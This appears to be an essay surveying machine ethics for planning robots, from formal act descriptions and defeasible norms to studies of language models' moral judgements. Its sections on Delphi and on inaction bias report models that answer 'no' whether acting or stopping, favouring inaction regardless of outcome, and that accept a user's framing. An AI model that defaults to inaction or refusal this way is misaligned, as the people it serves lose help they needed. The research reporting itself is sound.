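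Using several theories makes the planner less dependent on any one of them, but it gives the modeller more to encode. For example, the theory that allows stealing with compensation is useless unless Hal has a way to leave money, which the simplest version does not include. One theory also cannot make up for what the modeller has left out of another. If the modeller forgets to mark a transition as theft, the theory against stealing does not apply to it, and the planner treats the transition as if it had been approved.

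## Working out the moral description from the planned steps

Someone who watched Hal carry off his neighbour's insulin could infer that he had stolen it because it was hers and she had not agreed. They would not need a mark on the transition to tell them. Lindner (2020), in *Permissibility-Under-A-Description Reasoning for Deontological Robots*, tries to make a program do the same. The abstract, on Aarhus University's conference pages, combines the deontological view that acts are good or bad in themselves with the view that people always act under some description. The program therefore infers descriptions from the steps a robot carries out, and the modeller can attach deontological values to these descriptions instead of the operators.

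### Names, contexts, causes and reasons

The documentation of Lindner's program, *Terminological reasoning about actions in action plans*, explains how it works. The user supplies two files. One contains the planning domain, with its operators, events, initial state and goal, and the plan. The other is an *ontology*, a set of definitions of types of act, written in a standard language for defining concepts in terms of other concepts. The program then turns each step of the plan into a record with four parts:

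- the name that the modeller gave the operator
- the context, meaning the state in which the agent applies it
- the facts that it causes
- the reasons for which the agent performs it

Finally, the program finds every type in the ontology whose definition fits the record. The ontology for the trolley problem defines *Kill* as causing a death and *Rescue* as causing someone not to be dead. In the record for *pull*, the context is that everyone is alive and the trolley is not heading left. Pulling causes the trolley to go left, the one person to die and the five to survive, and the agent's reason for pulling is that the five survive. The program therefore describes this step as *Rescue*, *Kill* and *pull*. If the modeller had called the operator *op1*, the program would still have classified it as *Kill* and *Rescue*.

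The program also describes the plan as a whole. In another example, an agent flips a light switch twice, starting in the dark. The first flip is of the type *TurnOn* and the second of the type *TurnOff*, but the whole plan has no description except "plan", because it causes nothing. According to the documentation, such an agent might explain that it switches the light on and off because it wants to. (When the user asks about the flips one at a time, the printed answers are the other way round, which contradicts this explanation.)

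Describing whole plans helps with the locked house, where neither forcing the door nor entering is a break-in by itself. We could define *BreakIn* as anything an agent does, in a context where it is outside and has no consent, that causes it to be inside and the door frame to be damaged. The plans ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩ and ⟨break-in, treat⟩ both fit this definition. The woman with the jammed door can still have her door forced, because the context is different.

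But suppose the robot leaves after treating the patient. The plan as a whole no longer causes the robot to be inside, just as flipping the switch twice does not cause the light to be on, so the definition no longer fits. A definition of breaking in therefore has to apply to parts of a plan, such as the first two steps, as well as to single steps and whole plans.

### "By" and "counts as"

Lindner's definitions automate the relation that Goldman called *level-generation* in *A Theory of Human Action*. One act generates another, roughly, if the agent does the second by doing the first. Sometimes the link is causal, as when John turns on the light by flipping the switch. Sometimes it is a convention, as when a driver signals by putting an arm out of the window. It can also depend only on the circumstances, as when someone outjumps George by jumping further than he did. Goldman's last kind adds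 a detail about how the agent acted, as when saying "hello" generates saying it loudly.

At the locked house, the robot splinters the frame by pushing on the door, and the link between these two acts is causal. It enters without consent by walking into the hall, and this link depends on a circumstance, the lack of consent. Forcing the door does not generate entering, since the robot does one and then the other. But the two steps together amount to breaking in, given the conventions people share about homes.

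The legal scholar John Mikhail used Goldman's idea to explain moral intuitions. On his account, people who hear a story about an action represent it as a tree of acts, linked by generation, and judge it by this tree rather than by the storyteller's wording. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he compares this ability with the knowledge of grammar that Noam Chomsky attributes to speakers of a language. He argues that two legal rules, which people know without being able to state them, explain a large class of judgements about trolley cases. One prohibits intentional battery, roughly harmful contact without consent, and the other is the principle of double effect. A story about a man on a footbridge need not mention battery, because listeners can infer it from the push, the harm and the lack of consent.

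Mikhail says the initial evidence at least modestly supports the idea of an innate moral faculty. Joshua Greene and colleagues explain the same intuitions by a mixture of emotional responses and abstract reasoning. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) tested act trees in a series of studies in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*. Some of the findings surprised them, and they needed three further studies to explain these, but they argue that the trees capture people's representations of actions better than an alternative method does. They also recommend the trees to researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence.

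A program can use such trees whether or not the faculty is innate. According to *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, Mikhail wants principles that generate all the intuitions and assign a structure to each, not just a list of them. The numbers a modeller gives to operators are much like the list, while Lindner's definitions are closer to the principles.

Philosophers and logicians have studied the conventional links separately. John Searle gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of printed paper counts as money. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned this into a logic in 1996. In their notation, φ ⇒ₛ ψ means that φ counts as ψ in the institution *s*, so if φ is true, ψ is officially true in that institution. Raising a hand at an auction, for example, counts as a bid only if its rules make it one. Davide Grossi and colleagues later interpreted many counts-as rules as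 classifications, so that every X is a Y within a certain context. Lindner's program checks the same relation when it compares a record with a definition.

De Vos and Padget (2008) trace the idea to Goldman, Searle, and Jones and Sergot in their lecture slides, *CM30174 + CM50206 Introduction to Intelligent Agents*, and show how to build it into software. Their system observes events in the world and generates institutional events from them when the stated conditions hold. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, distinguish counting as something from causing it. Pushing a locked door causes the frame to splinter whatever rules people accept, but it counts as part of a break-in only because of those rules. Their logic also represents the role an agent plays, which would help with the locked house, since a firefighter may have the authority to force a door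 when a neighbour does not.

### A rule for breaking in

We can now write a counts-as rule for the robot. Let s₀, …, sₙ be the states that a plan passes through, and let aᵢ be the operator that leads from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. The plan counts as breaking in if it has steps *i* and *j*, with *i* ≤ *j*, such that:

1. frame=intact holds in sᵢ, and the robot's operator aᵢ has the effect frame:=damaged.
2. at=outside holds in sⱼ, and at=inside holds in sⱼ₊₁.
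3. consent=no holds in sⱼ.

In the plan ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩, the robot damages the frame at step 0 and goes inside at step 1, so the rule applies with *i* = 0 and *j* = 1. In ⟨break-in, treat⟩, both changes happen at step 0, so it applies with *i* = *j* = 0. Both plans therefore get the same description, and any norm about breaking in gives them the same verdict. This means the rule passes the invariance test for these encodings, which the numbers on operators could pass only if some innocent steps were counted as wrong. The rule would have failed if it had required the damage to come before the entry (*i* < *j*), although that sounds like a natural way to describe a break-in.

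| Case | Does the robot damage the frame? | Does it go in without consent? | Breaking in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked house, two operators for getting in | Yes, at step 0 | Yes, at step 1 | Yes |
| Locked house, one operator for getting in | Yes, at step 0 | Yes, at step 0 | Yes |
| The robot treats the patient and then leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot forces the door but stays outside | Yes | No | No |
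| A woman asks the robot to force her jammed door | Yes | No | No |
| A burglar broke the frame an hour earlier | No | Yes | No |

Unlike the temporal formula against breaking in, the rule distinguishes the burglar's damage from the robot's, because its first condition requires one of the robot's own operators to cause the damage.

The rule is still too broad. Suppose the door is open, and the robot dents the frame with its trolley and then goes in uninvited. All three conditions hold, but most people would call this clumsy trespassing. We could add a fourth condition, that the robot would not have got in without the damaging step. This excludes the trolley case, but it would also excuse a robot that forced the door just before somebody else would have opened it, which is a familiar problem with but-for tests.

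Other encodings can also prevent the rule from applying. A planning tool might merge forcing the door, entering, treating the patient and leaving into one operator. The robot would be outside before and after this operator, so no state in the plan would contain at=inside. To describe the plan correctly, the program would have to record the parts of each merged operator and apply the rule to those.

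The rule also depends on the modeller's choice of variables. It does not apply to the encoding in which *door* has the values locked and broken, because that encoding has no variable for the frame. A modeller could define using force as either frame:=damaged or door:=broken and rewrite the rule in terms of force, but someone would have to do this for every new set of variables. With the rule, the verdict no longer depends on how the modeller divides up the operators, provided that the intermediate states remain, but it still depends on which variables represent the facts.

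### An exception for emergencies

The rule describes what the robot did but does not forbid it. To judge the act, we need a norm, such as "breaking in is forbidden". This norm would forbid the robot from breaking in to help the patient on the floor, so we also want to say that breaking in is not forbidden in an emergency. In ordinary logic, these two statements contradict each other when the robot breaks in during an emergency. We could write the exception into the norm, but the program would then have to prove that there was no emergency before it could conclude that an ordinary break-in was forbidden.

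A *defeasible* rule avoids this, because it holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. Suppose the modeller adds variables for an emergency and for a standing refusal, meaning that the occupant has told the robot never to come in, whatever happens. The norms could then be:

1. Breaking in is forbidden.
2. Breaking in during an emergency is not forbidden.
3. Breaking in against a standing refusal is forbidden, even in an emergency.

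Each norm overrides those above it. Given only the fact that the robot broke in, a program concludes that this was forbidden. Adding the fact that someone had collapsed inside removes that conclusion, and then adding the standing refusal restores it. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic*, because new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

The third norm reflects one view of whether a refusal still counts after the occupant has collapsed. A modeller who holds the opposite view can delete the norm without changing the operators or the definition of breaking in, which is easier than finding the right number for *force-door*.

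Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, chose a non-monotonic logic because alternative options, indirect consequences or extenuating circumstances can overturn a moral judgement. In the programming language they use, "not" in front of a statement means that the program cannot derive it. In this style, the three norms become two lines:

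- forbidden, if broke-in and not excused
- excused, if emergency and not refused

The program therefore assumes that there was no emergency or refusal unless the model contains one. If the modeller forgets to include one, the robot leaves the patient without help in an emergency or overrides the refusal.

Counts-as rules can have exceptions too. For example, an actor who forces a door on a film set has not broken in, so the definition of breaking in should include this exception. In *A computational framework for institutional agency*, Governatori and Rotolo use a non-monotonic logic to model the power to create obligations and other legal positions.

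An emergency is different, at least if D'Arcy is right that special circumstances change how we evaluate an act but not its description. If we put the exception for emergencies into the definition of breaking in, the robot has not broken in, and a rule that anyone who breaks in must pay for the damage does not apply. If we attach the exception to the norm, the robot has broken in permissibly, and its owner may still have to pay for a new frame. The second option seems closer to how people would deal with the occupant afterwards.

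### Combining several descriptions

The robot's plan is both a break-in and a rescue. According to the documentation of Lindner's program, the moral evaluation of an action may depend on the description chosen, so the program needs a policy for combining the descriptions it finds.

One policy is to forbid a plan if any of its descriptions is forbidden. A robot then cannot escape a norm by choosing a flattering description of what it does. But if killing is forbidden, pulling the lever is forbidden too, even though it is also a rescue. Each forbidden type the modeller adds to the ontology can only reduce the number of permissible plans.

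Another policy is to judge a plan only by the description under which the agent intends it. Lindner's records contain the agent's reasons, so a program could apply this policy. It would permit the robot to rescue the patient and forbid the thief from stealing the necklace. But it would also permit a delivery robot to break through a stranger's house to save four minutes, since the robot intends only to deliver its parcel on time. For the same reason, it would excuse the man at Anscombe's pump who wants only his wages.

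In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon argues that permissibility only appears to depend on the agent's reasons. A terrorist campaign seems to differ morally from tactical bombing that kills as many non-combatants, and the difference may seem to lie in the agents' aims. Scanlon thinks this appearance comes from confusing an assessment of whether an action is permissible with an assessment of how the agent decided what to do. A program could keep the two assessments apart by using only contexts and causes to decide whether the robot may go in, and reporting the robot's reasons separately. The delivery robot would then have no excuse for going in. However, some descriptions include a reason, as burglary often does, and a program that ignored reasons could not apply those descriptions.

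The most promising policy is probably to forbid a plan if any of its descriptions is forbidden, but to allow exceptions to the norms. The delivery robot breaks in without an emergency, so its plan is impermissible. The rescuing robot also breaks in, but the patient's condition defeats the norm. The patient's need for help justifies the break-in, and it would not be enough for the robot's owner to call the plan a rescue. Mikhail's model similarly combines a prohibition of battery with a principle that can justify some harmful acts.

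This policy still requires the modeller to make moral decisions about which norms override which. With ten types of act, there are 45 pairs that might conflict, and the right decision for a pair may depend on the circumstances. A broken promise may matter less than a rescue but more than a small favour. However, anyone who disagrees with one of these decisions can now find it and argue about it.

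### Attaching norms to facts

A modeller could forbid certain facts and so avoid defining acts at all. Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020), in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, give the example of a self-driving vehicle that has to take its passengers to hospital as fast as possible. It can take a slow side road or the highway, where it must present an identity at a toll. It receives a fine if it presents its own identity, A, but it can lie and avoid the fine by presenting another identity, B.

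Reaching the hospital is worth 10, taking the highway 5, the fine −6 and the lie −2. The side road gives a total of 10, the highway with a fine gives 9, and the highway with a lie gives 13. If only the totals mattered, the vehicle would lie. But the model also includes a norm, ⟨prohibition, {lied=true}⟩, which rules out every plan that involves lying, so the best remaining plan is the side road.

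Like a counts-as rule, the norm does not depend on the names of operators, so it still applies if a planning tool merges them. The two differ if B becomes the vehicle's correct identity, perhaps because its owner has re-registered it. Presenting B is then honest, but the operator still makes lied=true. A counts-as rule could compare the identity the vehicle presents with its registered identity, and derive the lie only if they differ. It would also cover a third identity, C, if the modeller added one later. The planning task would need variables for both identities, which Jedwabny and colleagues do not need.

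Berreby and colleagues criticise an earlier program by Luís Pereira and colleagues for a similar reason. That program forbids intentional killing, but it determines whether a killing has occurred from a statement the programmer has attached to the action. Berreby and colleagues object that the program does almost no moral reasoning. They want the program to do this reasoning instead of the programmer, and they divide their own program into models of what happens, what causes what, what is good, and what is right.

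Their rules still rely on the programmer for some moral facts. In one of their theories of the good, an event that involves people is bad in relation to a right if it negates that right, and good in relation to it otherwise. The programmer has to state which events negate which rights. In the locked house example, a programmer might state that forcing the door involves the occupant but forget to state that it negates her right to refuse entry. The program would then classify forcing the door as good in relation to that right.

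### Missing facts and open-ended exceptions

Even a careful modeller would find it difficult to include everything that matters. Briggs shows this in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with a single, simple rule: a robot must not knock down any tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. Of the several towers in the room, the red one belongs to somebody who is absent. When the operator tells the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then tells it to stand in front of the red tower and go straight ahead, and it drives into the cans.

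The robot lacks a rule that connects going straight with destroying a tower. A programmer could easily add one, but the red tower might stand behind another, or a neighbouring tower might fall onto it. If the robot can also throw things, move towers and repaint them, the programmer has to consider many more cases. Briggs calls this the frame problem in moral domains. He uses the term to cover more than the problem of representing what stays the same, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose imaginary robots fail because they either overlook an important consequence of an action or spend all their time on unimportant ones. Even a robot with every rule it needed might take too long to apply them.

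Counts-as rules face the same difficulty. Our rule for breaking in covers the front door, but a robot could also remove a window without damaging anything, use a copied key, or persuade a child to let it in. A modeller can write a rule for each of these once somebody has thought of it, but then has to consider exceptions to the new rules. As with Anscombe's grocer, nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, and defeasible rules only make an exception easier to add once somebody has thought of it.

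The robot's information may also be false. In another version of Briggs's example, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green, and the robot believes him. Briggs then imagines a robot that trusts its own sensors but believes the operator when he says the owner has given him the tower. A third robot stops believing anything the operator says after an unethical command, which makes it useless to people who have only confused one tower with another. Ownership and consent are hard to check with a camera, so a robot outside a locked house may have to rely on a person who says he lives there.

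Briggs suggests that the robot could ask what the operator knows and wants. If the robot objects that going straight would knock down the red tower, an operator who has made a mistake can apologise and change the command. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) continue this work in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, with robots that can hold simple dialogues about why they reject a command.

A plan also describes only what is expected to happen. Ismail, in *On the Syntax and Semantics of Effect*, points out that theories of action usually start from an account of which actions took place, whereas an acting agent has to work out what it has done. He calls this the *event categorization problem*. Before the robot forces the door, our rule can rely on the effect frame:=damaged. Afterwards, the robot has to find out whether the frame splintered or the lock gave way, and it may need to know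 this before it can say whether it broke in.

People may disagree about the description even when they have all the facts. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues ran six studies, with 2,541 participants in total, on how people apply rules whose literal meaning conflicts with deeper values. Participants' judgements about whether a rule was good, and about the character of the person who might have broken it, influenced how they applied it, sometimes against its literal wording.

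These studies were about applying rules in general, but people may well treat the term "breaking in" similarly. Someone who admires the rescue might deny that the robot broke in, while someone who dislikes having robots near the house might insist that it did. In that case, people's moral judgements partly determine their descriptions, whereas Lindner's program needs a fixed description before it can produce a verdict.

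## Language models that judge actions from their wording

Unlike Lindner's program, a language model does not need a definition of breaking in to find a break-in. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. If that text includes news reports, novels and court judgments that describe break-ins, the model can connect the phrase "breaking in" with locks, owners and consent without a modeller's help. But it judges the sentence it receives, and planners do not produce sentences, so a person or another program first has to put the planned steps into words.

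### Three sentences for one plan

The plan for the locked house, ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩, makes all three of these sentences true.

| Sentence | What it conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The robot enters the house | The robot goes from outside to inside | The damage, the lack of consent, the patient |
| The robot breaks into the house | The force, the entry and the lack of consent | The patient and her treatment |
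| The robot reaches the patient | The entry and the person in need | The damage and the lack of consent |

Someone who heard only the first sentence would probably find nothing to judge. The second sounds like a crime and the third like good news. A model could give three different verdicts without misinterpreting any of the sentences, because each leaves out something that matters. It would be a mistake to treat any one of those verdicts as a verdict on the plan. The deontological test failed the invariance test because its verdict depended on how the modeller divided up the operators, whereas a language model's verdict can depend on how someone summarises them.

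A longer sentence helps, such as "The robot forces the locked door of a house, damaging the frame, and treats a woman who has collapsed inside and has not agreed to its coming in." This includes nearly everything in the planning task. But "has not agreed" is true whether nobody has asked the woman or she has told the robot never to come in. Many readers would assume the first, because she has collapsed. A model's verdict may depend on the same assumption and might not show it.

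### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, built Delphi, a language model designed to predict moral judgements. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mainly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi takes a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", classifies it as good, bad or neutral, and adds a few words such as "it's bad". On examples not used in its training, it matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the general-purpose model GPT-4. Delphi had the advantage of being trained on labels from the same collection.

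Delphi's verdicts change with the circumstances, which a fixed number on an operator cannot do. Delphi judges that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. To test this more systematically, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add context to simple actions. When the added context made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's judgements always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases they moved by the same amount.

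Delphi also responds to small changes in wording. Jiang and colleagues gave it 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and it disagreed with 1.3% of them. When they inserted "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the figure fell to 0.2%. The two versions differ in meaning, because the first can be a report of how things are, but a test of whether Delphi respects these rights would still give slightly different results depending on the version used.

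Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticised an earlier version of Delphi for judging situations with no context beyond a snippet of text. They point out that "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", one of Delphi's own examples, could mean that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim was holding it. They also cite an experiment in which people made different choices in moral dilemmas when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read about them. The criticism applies more strongly to plans, because Delphi's users at least describe situations they have in mind, whereas a program that summarises a plan may have no information beyond the encoding.

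### Changing the words but not the facts

A good judge's verdict should depend on the facts of a case and not on their wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether rewording changes models' verdicts, using 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A language model rewrote each story in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and found that all of them preserved the central conflict. Four other models then judged who was at fault.

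Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Changes in point of view, for example from a first-person account to a story about "the main person", altered 24.3%. A household robot could easily produce text from both points of view, by asking "May I force the door?" and by recording that "the robot forced the door".

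The format of the question mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models 1,200 of the stories in three formats, which differed in where the instructions appeared, whether the explanation came before the verdict, and whether there were any instructions. Only 35.7% of the cases received the same verdict in all three. Some of the disagreement may come from the format without instructions, because another model had to sort the free-form answers into five categories, and even human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of these answers. But the two formats with instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' answers.

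A simple formula shows why some verdicts survive such changes and others do not. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) models the probability of a verdict as

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, and θ is the model's leaning on the dilemma. The susceptibility to framing, *m*, is added under one wording and subtracted under the other, and *s* reflects how decisive the model is. If *m* and *s* are both 1, a strong leaning of θ = 2 gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73 under the two wordings, so the likelier verdict is the same. A weak leaning of θ = 0.5 gives 0.82 and 0.38, so the verdict flips. In general, the verdict flips whenever *m* is larger than the absolute value of θ. This fits Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases. Wording therefore has the most influence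 where people most want advice, such as when a robot must decide whether to override a refusal.

Models can also fail the other requirement, by keeping a verdict when the facts have changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) altered a few letters or words in 30 moral scenarios to change their meaning. For instance, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". In another scenario, people gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying "things for themselves", but the rating fell to −0.32 when that phrase became "food for their children". The small model GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions 3.7 and 3.81. Such a model might miss the difference between a woman who asked the robot to come in and one who asked it to keep out.

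Training can make a model's verdicts more consistent without making them less dependent on the user's framing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on moral argument reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the share of cases in which the model accepted the user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. If a robot's owner described its plan as a rescue, such a model might accept that description and consistently call the plan permissible.

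### Do models prefer inaction?

People judge harmful acts somewhat more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models favour inaction more than people do. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on an employer. The models recommended inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

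Both tendencies appeared again in a second study, with 474 new participants and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, and in a third, with everyday conflicts from the internet. The fourth study compared versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both tendencies, but neither the version trained only on text nor one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did. This suggests that the preference for inaction comes from teaching models to be acceptable assistants, not from the texts they learn from, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

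Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) include more recent models in *OMIT the Action*. In one of their dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and someone who wants the deer to live should answer the other way round. A model that answers "no" both times favours inaction whatever happens to the deer.

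Lee and colleagues started with 680 dilemmas that have no obvious answer. They kept the 218 on which a model consistently favoured opposite outcomes when told to reason as different kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. The table gives the results for five of the models they tested.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
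| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

On average, the models answered "no" to both versions of 16.6% of the dilemmas, but Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to bring out the bias. In a random sample from the whole pool, the same models averaged 7.5%. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o answered "yes" twice more often than "no" twice, so not every model leans towards inaction. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether these models still favour inaction more than people do. It also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions.

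Either tendency would have the same practical effect in the case of the locked house. Suppose the robot waits for permission and queries a model about whether to force the door. The model's answer is no, and the patient goes untreated. If the robot has already started on the door and a supervising program queries the model about whether to stop it, the answer is again no, and the robot breaks in. The verdict on the plan would then depend on whether the robot had already begun it.

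Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in eight mostly smaller models. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the share of double "no" answers fell from 30.0% to 14.0%. Stating a moral principle first reduced it to 20.7%. Some of the answers changed to "yes" both times, but the share of consistent answers also rose, from 63.7% to 71.7% with step-by-step reasoning and to 68.2% with a stated principle. Other methods made the bias worse. Asking a model to imagine the reversed situation before its final answer raised the share of double "no" answers to 56.7%. Stating a principle also raised the share for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 49.1% to 89.6%.

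### Planning with the names removed

Renaming *force-door* does not affect a classical planner, but it could affect a language model that reads the plan. Researchers have tested this on planning problems using the blocks world, a standard domain in which a robot hand stacks blocks in a given order. Mystery Blocksworld, a version that *AlgoPilot* (2026) includes among its tasks, gives the actions of picking up and stacking blocks names such as *attack*, *succumb* and *overcome*. The preconditions and effects are the same, so translating the names turns any plan for one version into a plan for the other.

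*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 blocks-world problems with more and more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to try, but more of its plans contained malformed steps or steps whose preconditions did not hold.

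Stronger models depend much less on the names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, note that this kind of renaming made language models fail almost completely in earlier evaluations. They tested newer models on 360 harder problems from eight domains, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
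|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% of its solutions, though it needed much more reasoning to find the rest. In four of the domains, its reasoning showed that it recognised a familiar puzzle from the structure alone. In the other four, it did nearly as well without this help, losing only seven solutions.

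These tests measured whether models can find a plan, not whether they can judge one. A perfect planner can ignore names because the preconditions and effects contain everything it needs, but a moral judge needs some of them. If we replaced every name in the locked house example with a random string, the task would have five variables with two values each, and no amount of reasoning could reveal that one of them concerned a person's consent. A moral judge therefore has to take the meaning of the *variables* from their names while ignoring flattering or alarming names for the *operators*. It should treat *force-door* and *rescue-access* alike, and should not object when a robot "attacks" a block by picking it up. Researchers could test this by renaming only the operators in a plan and comparing a model's moral verdicts before and after.

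### Everyday knowledge or explicit premises

The main argument for language models is that they can handle cases modellers leave out. No modeller could list every exception, but a language model does not need such a list. It can recognise that a robot with a copied key may be entering without permission, or that an actor on a film set has not broken in, without a rule for either case.

An advantage of a formal judge is that we can inspect its premises. When the program by Lindner and colleagues forbids the rescue, we can find the number or the effect responsible and dispute it. The program also gives the same verdict every time for the same encoding. A language model may return "permissible" on the unstated assumption that the woman would have agreed. Asking for an explanation helps only if the explanation includes the assumptions that affected the verdict.

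Repeatability matters less than it seems to, however, because the formal verdicts also change when another modeller encodes the same house. Neither kind of judge passes the invariance test in general. But we can trace a change in a formal verdict to a particular line of the encoding, whereas Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had to make thousands of edits to find out which ones changed the models' verdicts. Being able to trace the reason seems worth a good deal of extra work by the modeller when a robot may force its way into people's homes. A formal judge could not replace a chatbot asked about a quarrel between flatmates, because nobody would write the encoding.

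### Combining the two

The two methods could share the work, with a language model proposing descriptions and a formal procedure deciding what follows from them. The system by Zhong and colleagues divides the work in a similar way, since a language model drafts ethical rules and an ordinary planner applies them. Jiang and colleagues built and tested a combined judge, Delphi-Hybrid, which works in four steps:

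1. It splits the description of an event into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and a language model generates paraphrases of the whole.
2. Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Another model lists likely causes and consequences of the event, and rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", use this list to produce further judgements.
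3. The program links any two judgements that contradict each other.
4. It searches for the best set of judgements to keep and takes a majority vote among them.

In the fourth step, the program gets points equal to the weight of each judgement it keeps, plus one point for each contradiction it avoids by dropping at least one of the two conflicting judgements. The weight is 3 for judgements of the original description and its paraphrases, and 1 for all others.

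In the locked house example, leaving out the paraphrases, suppose the description is "forcing a door to treat a patient" and Delphi's judgement of it is positive (3 points). Its judgement of "treating a patient" is also positive (1), but its judgement of "forcing a door" is negative (1), and a rule about obeying the law adds another negative judgement (1). Each positive judgement contradicts each negative one, which makes four contradictions. Keeping all the judgements earns 6 points. Dropping the two negative ones earns 4 points for the positive judgements and 4 for resolving the contradictions. This total of 8 is the maximum, so the verdict is favourable.

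Now suppose the description is "breaking into a house to treat a patient" and Delphi rates it unfavourably (3). Delphi also rates "breaking into a house" unfavourably (1), the rule about the law still counts against the action (1), and only "treating a patient" is rated favourably (1). Dropping that favourable rating avoids three contradictions and earns 5 + 3 = 8 points, again the maximum, but the verdict is unfavourable. The calculation is correct both times, and the verdicts differ because the descriptions are worded differently.

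The paraphrases protect against some differences of this kind but not this one, because the program keeps a paraphrase only if it and the original imply each other. "Breaking into a house" implies entering it, but entering does not imply breaking in, and neither implies reaching a patient. A program given one of the three sentences about the robot would therefore not find the other two.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult descriptions that users of a public demonstration had entered, such as committing genocide to create jobs, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary examples. Jiang and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because people can see which judgements led to a verdict and correct the rules. The improvement is modest, and the test used descriptions that people had written, not plans.

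For plans, the program could start from the states and effects instead of a sentence. A language model would propose descriptions, such as "break-in", "rescue" and "trespass", and list the facts each one requires. The program would check these facts against the plan, discard any description that did not fit, and apply defeasible norms to the rest. The model's knowledge would widen the range of descriptions, but a flattering label could not remove one that the facts support. The model could also identify missing facts, such as whether the occupant has refused help in advance, which may affect how a break-in during an emergency should be judged. The encoding has no variable for this refusal, so someone who knows the occupant would have to supply the answer.
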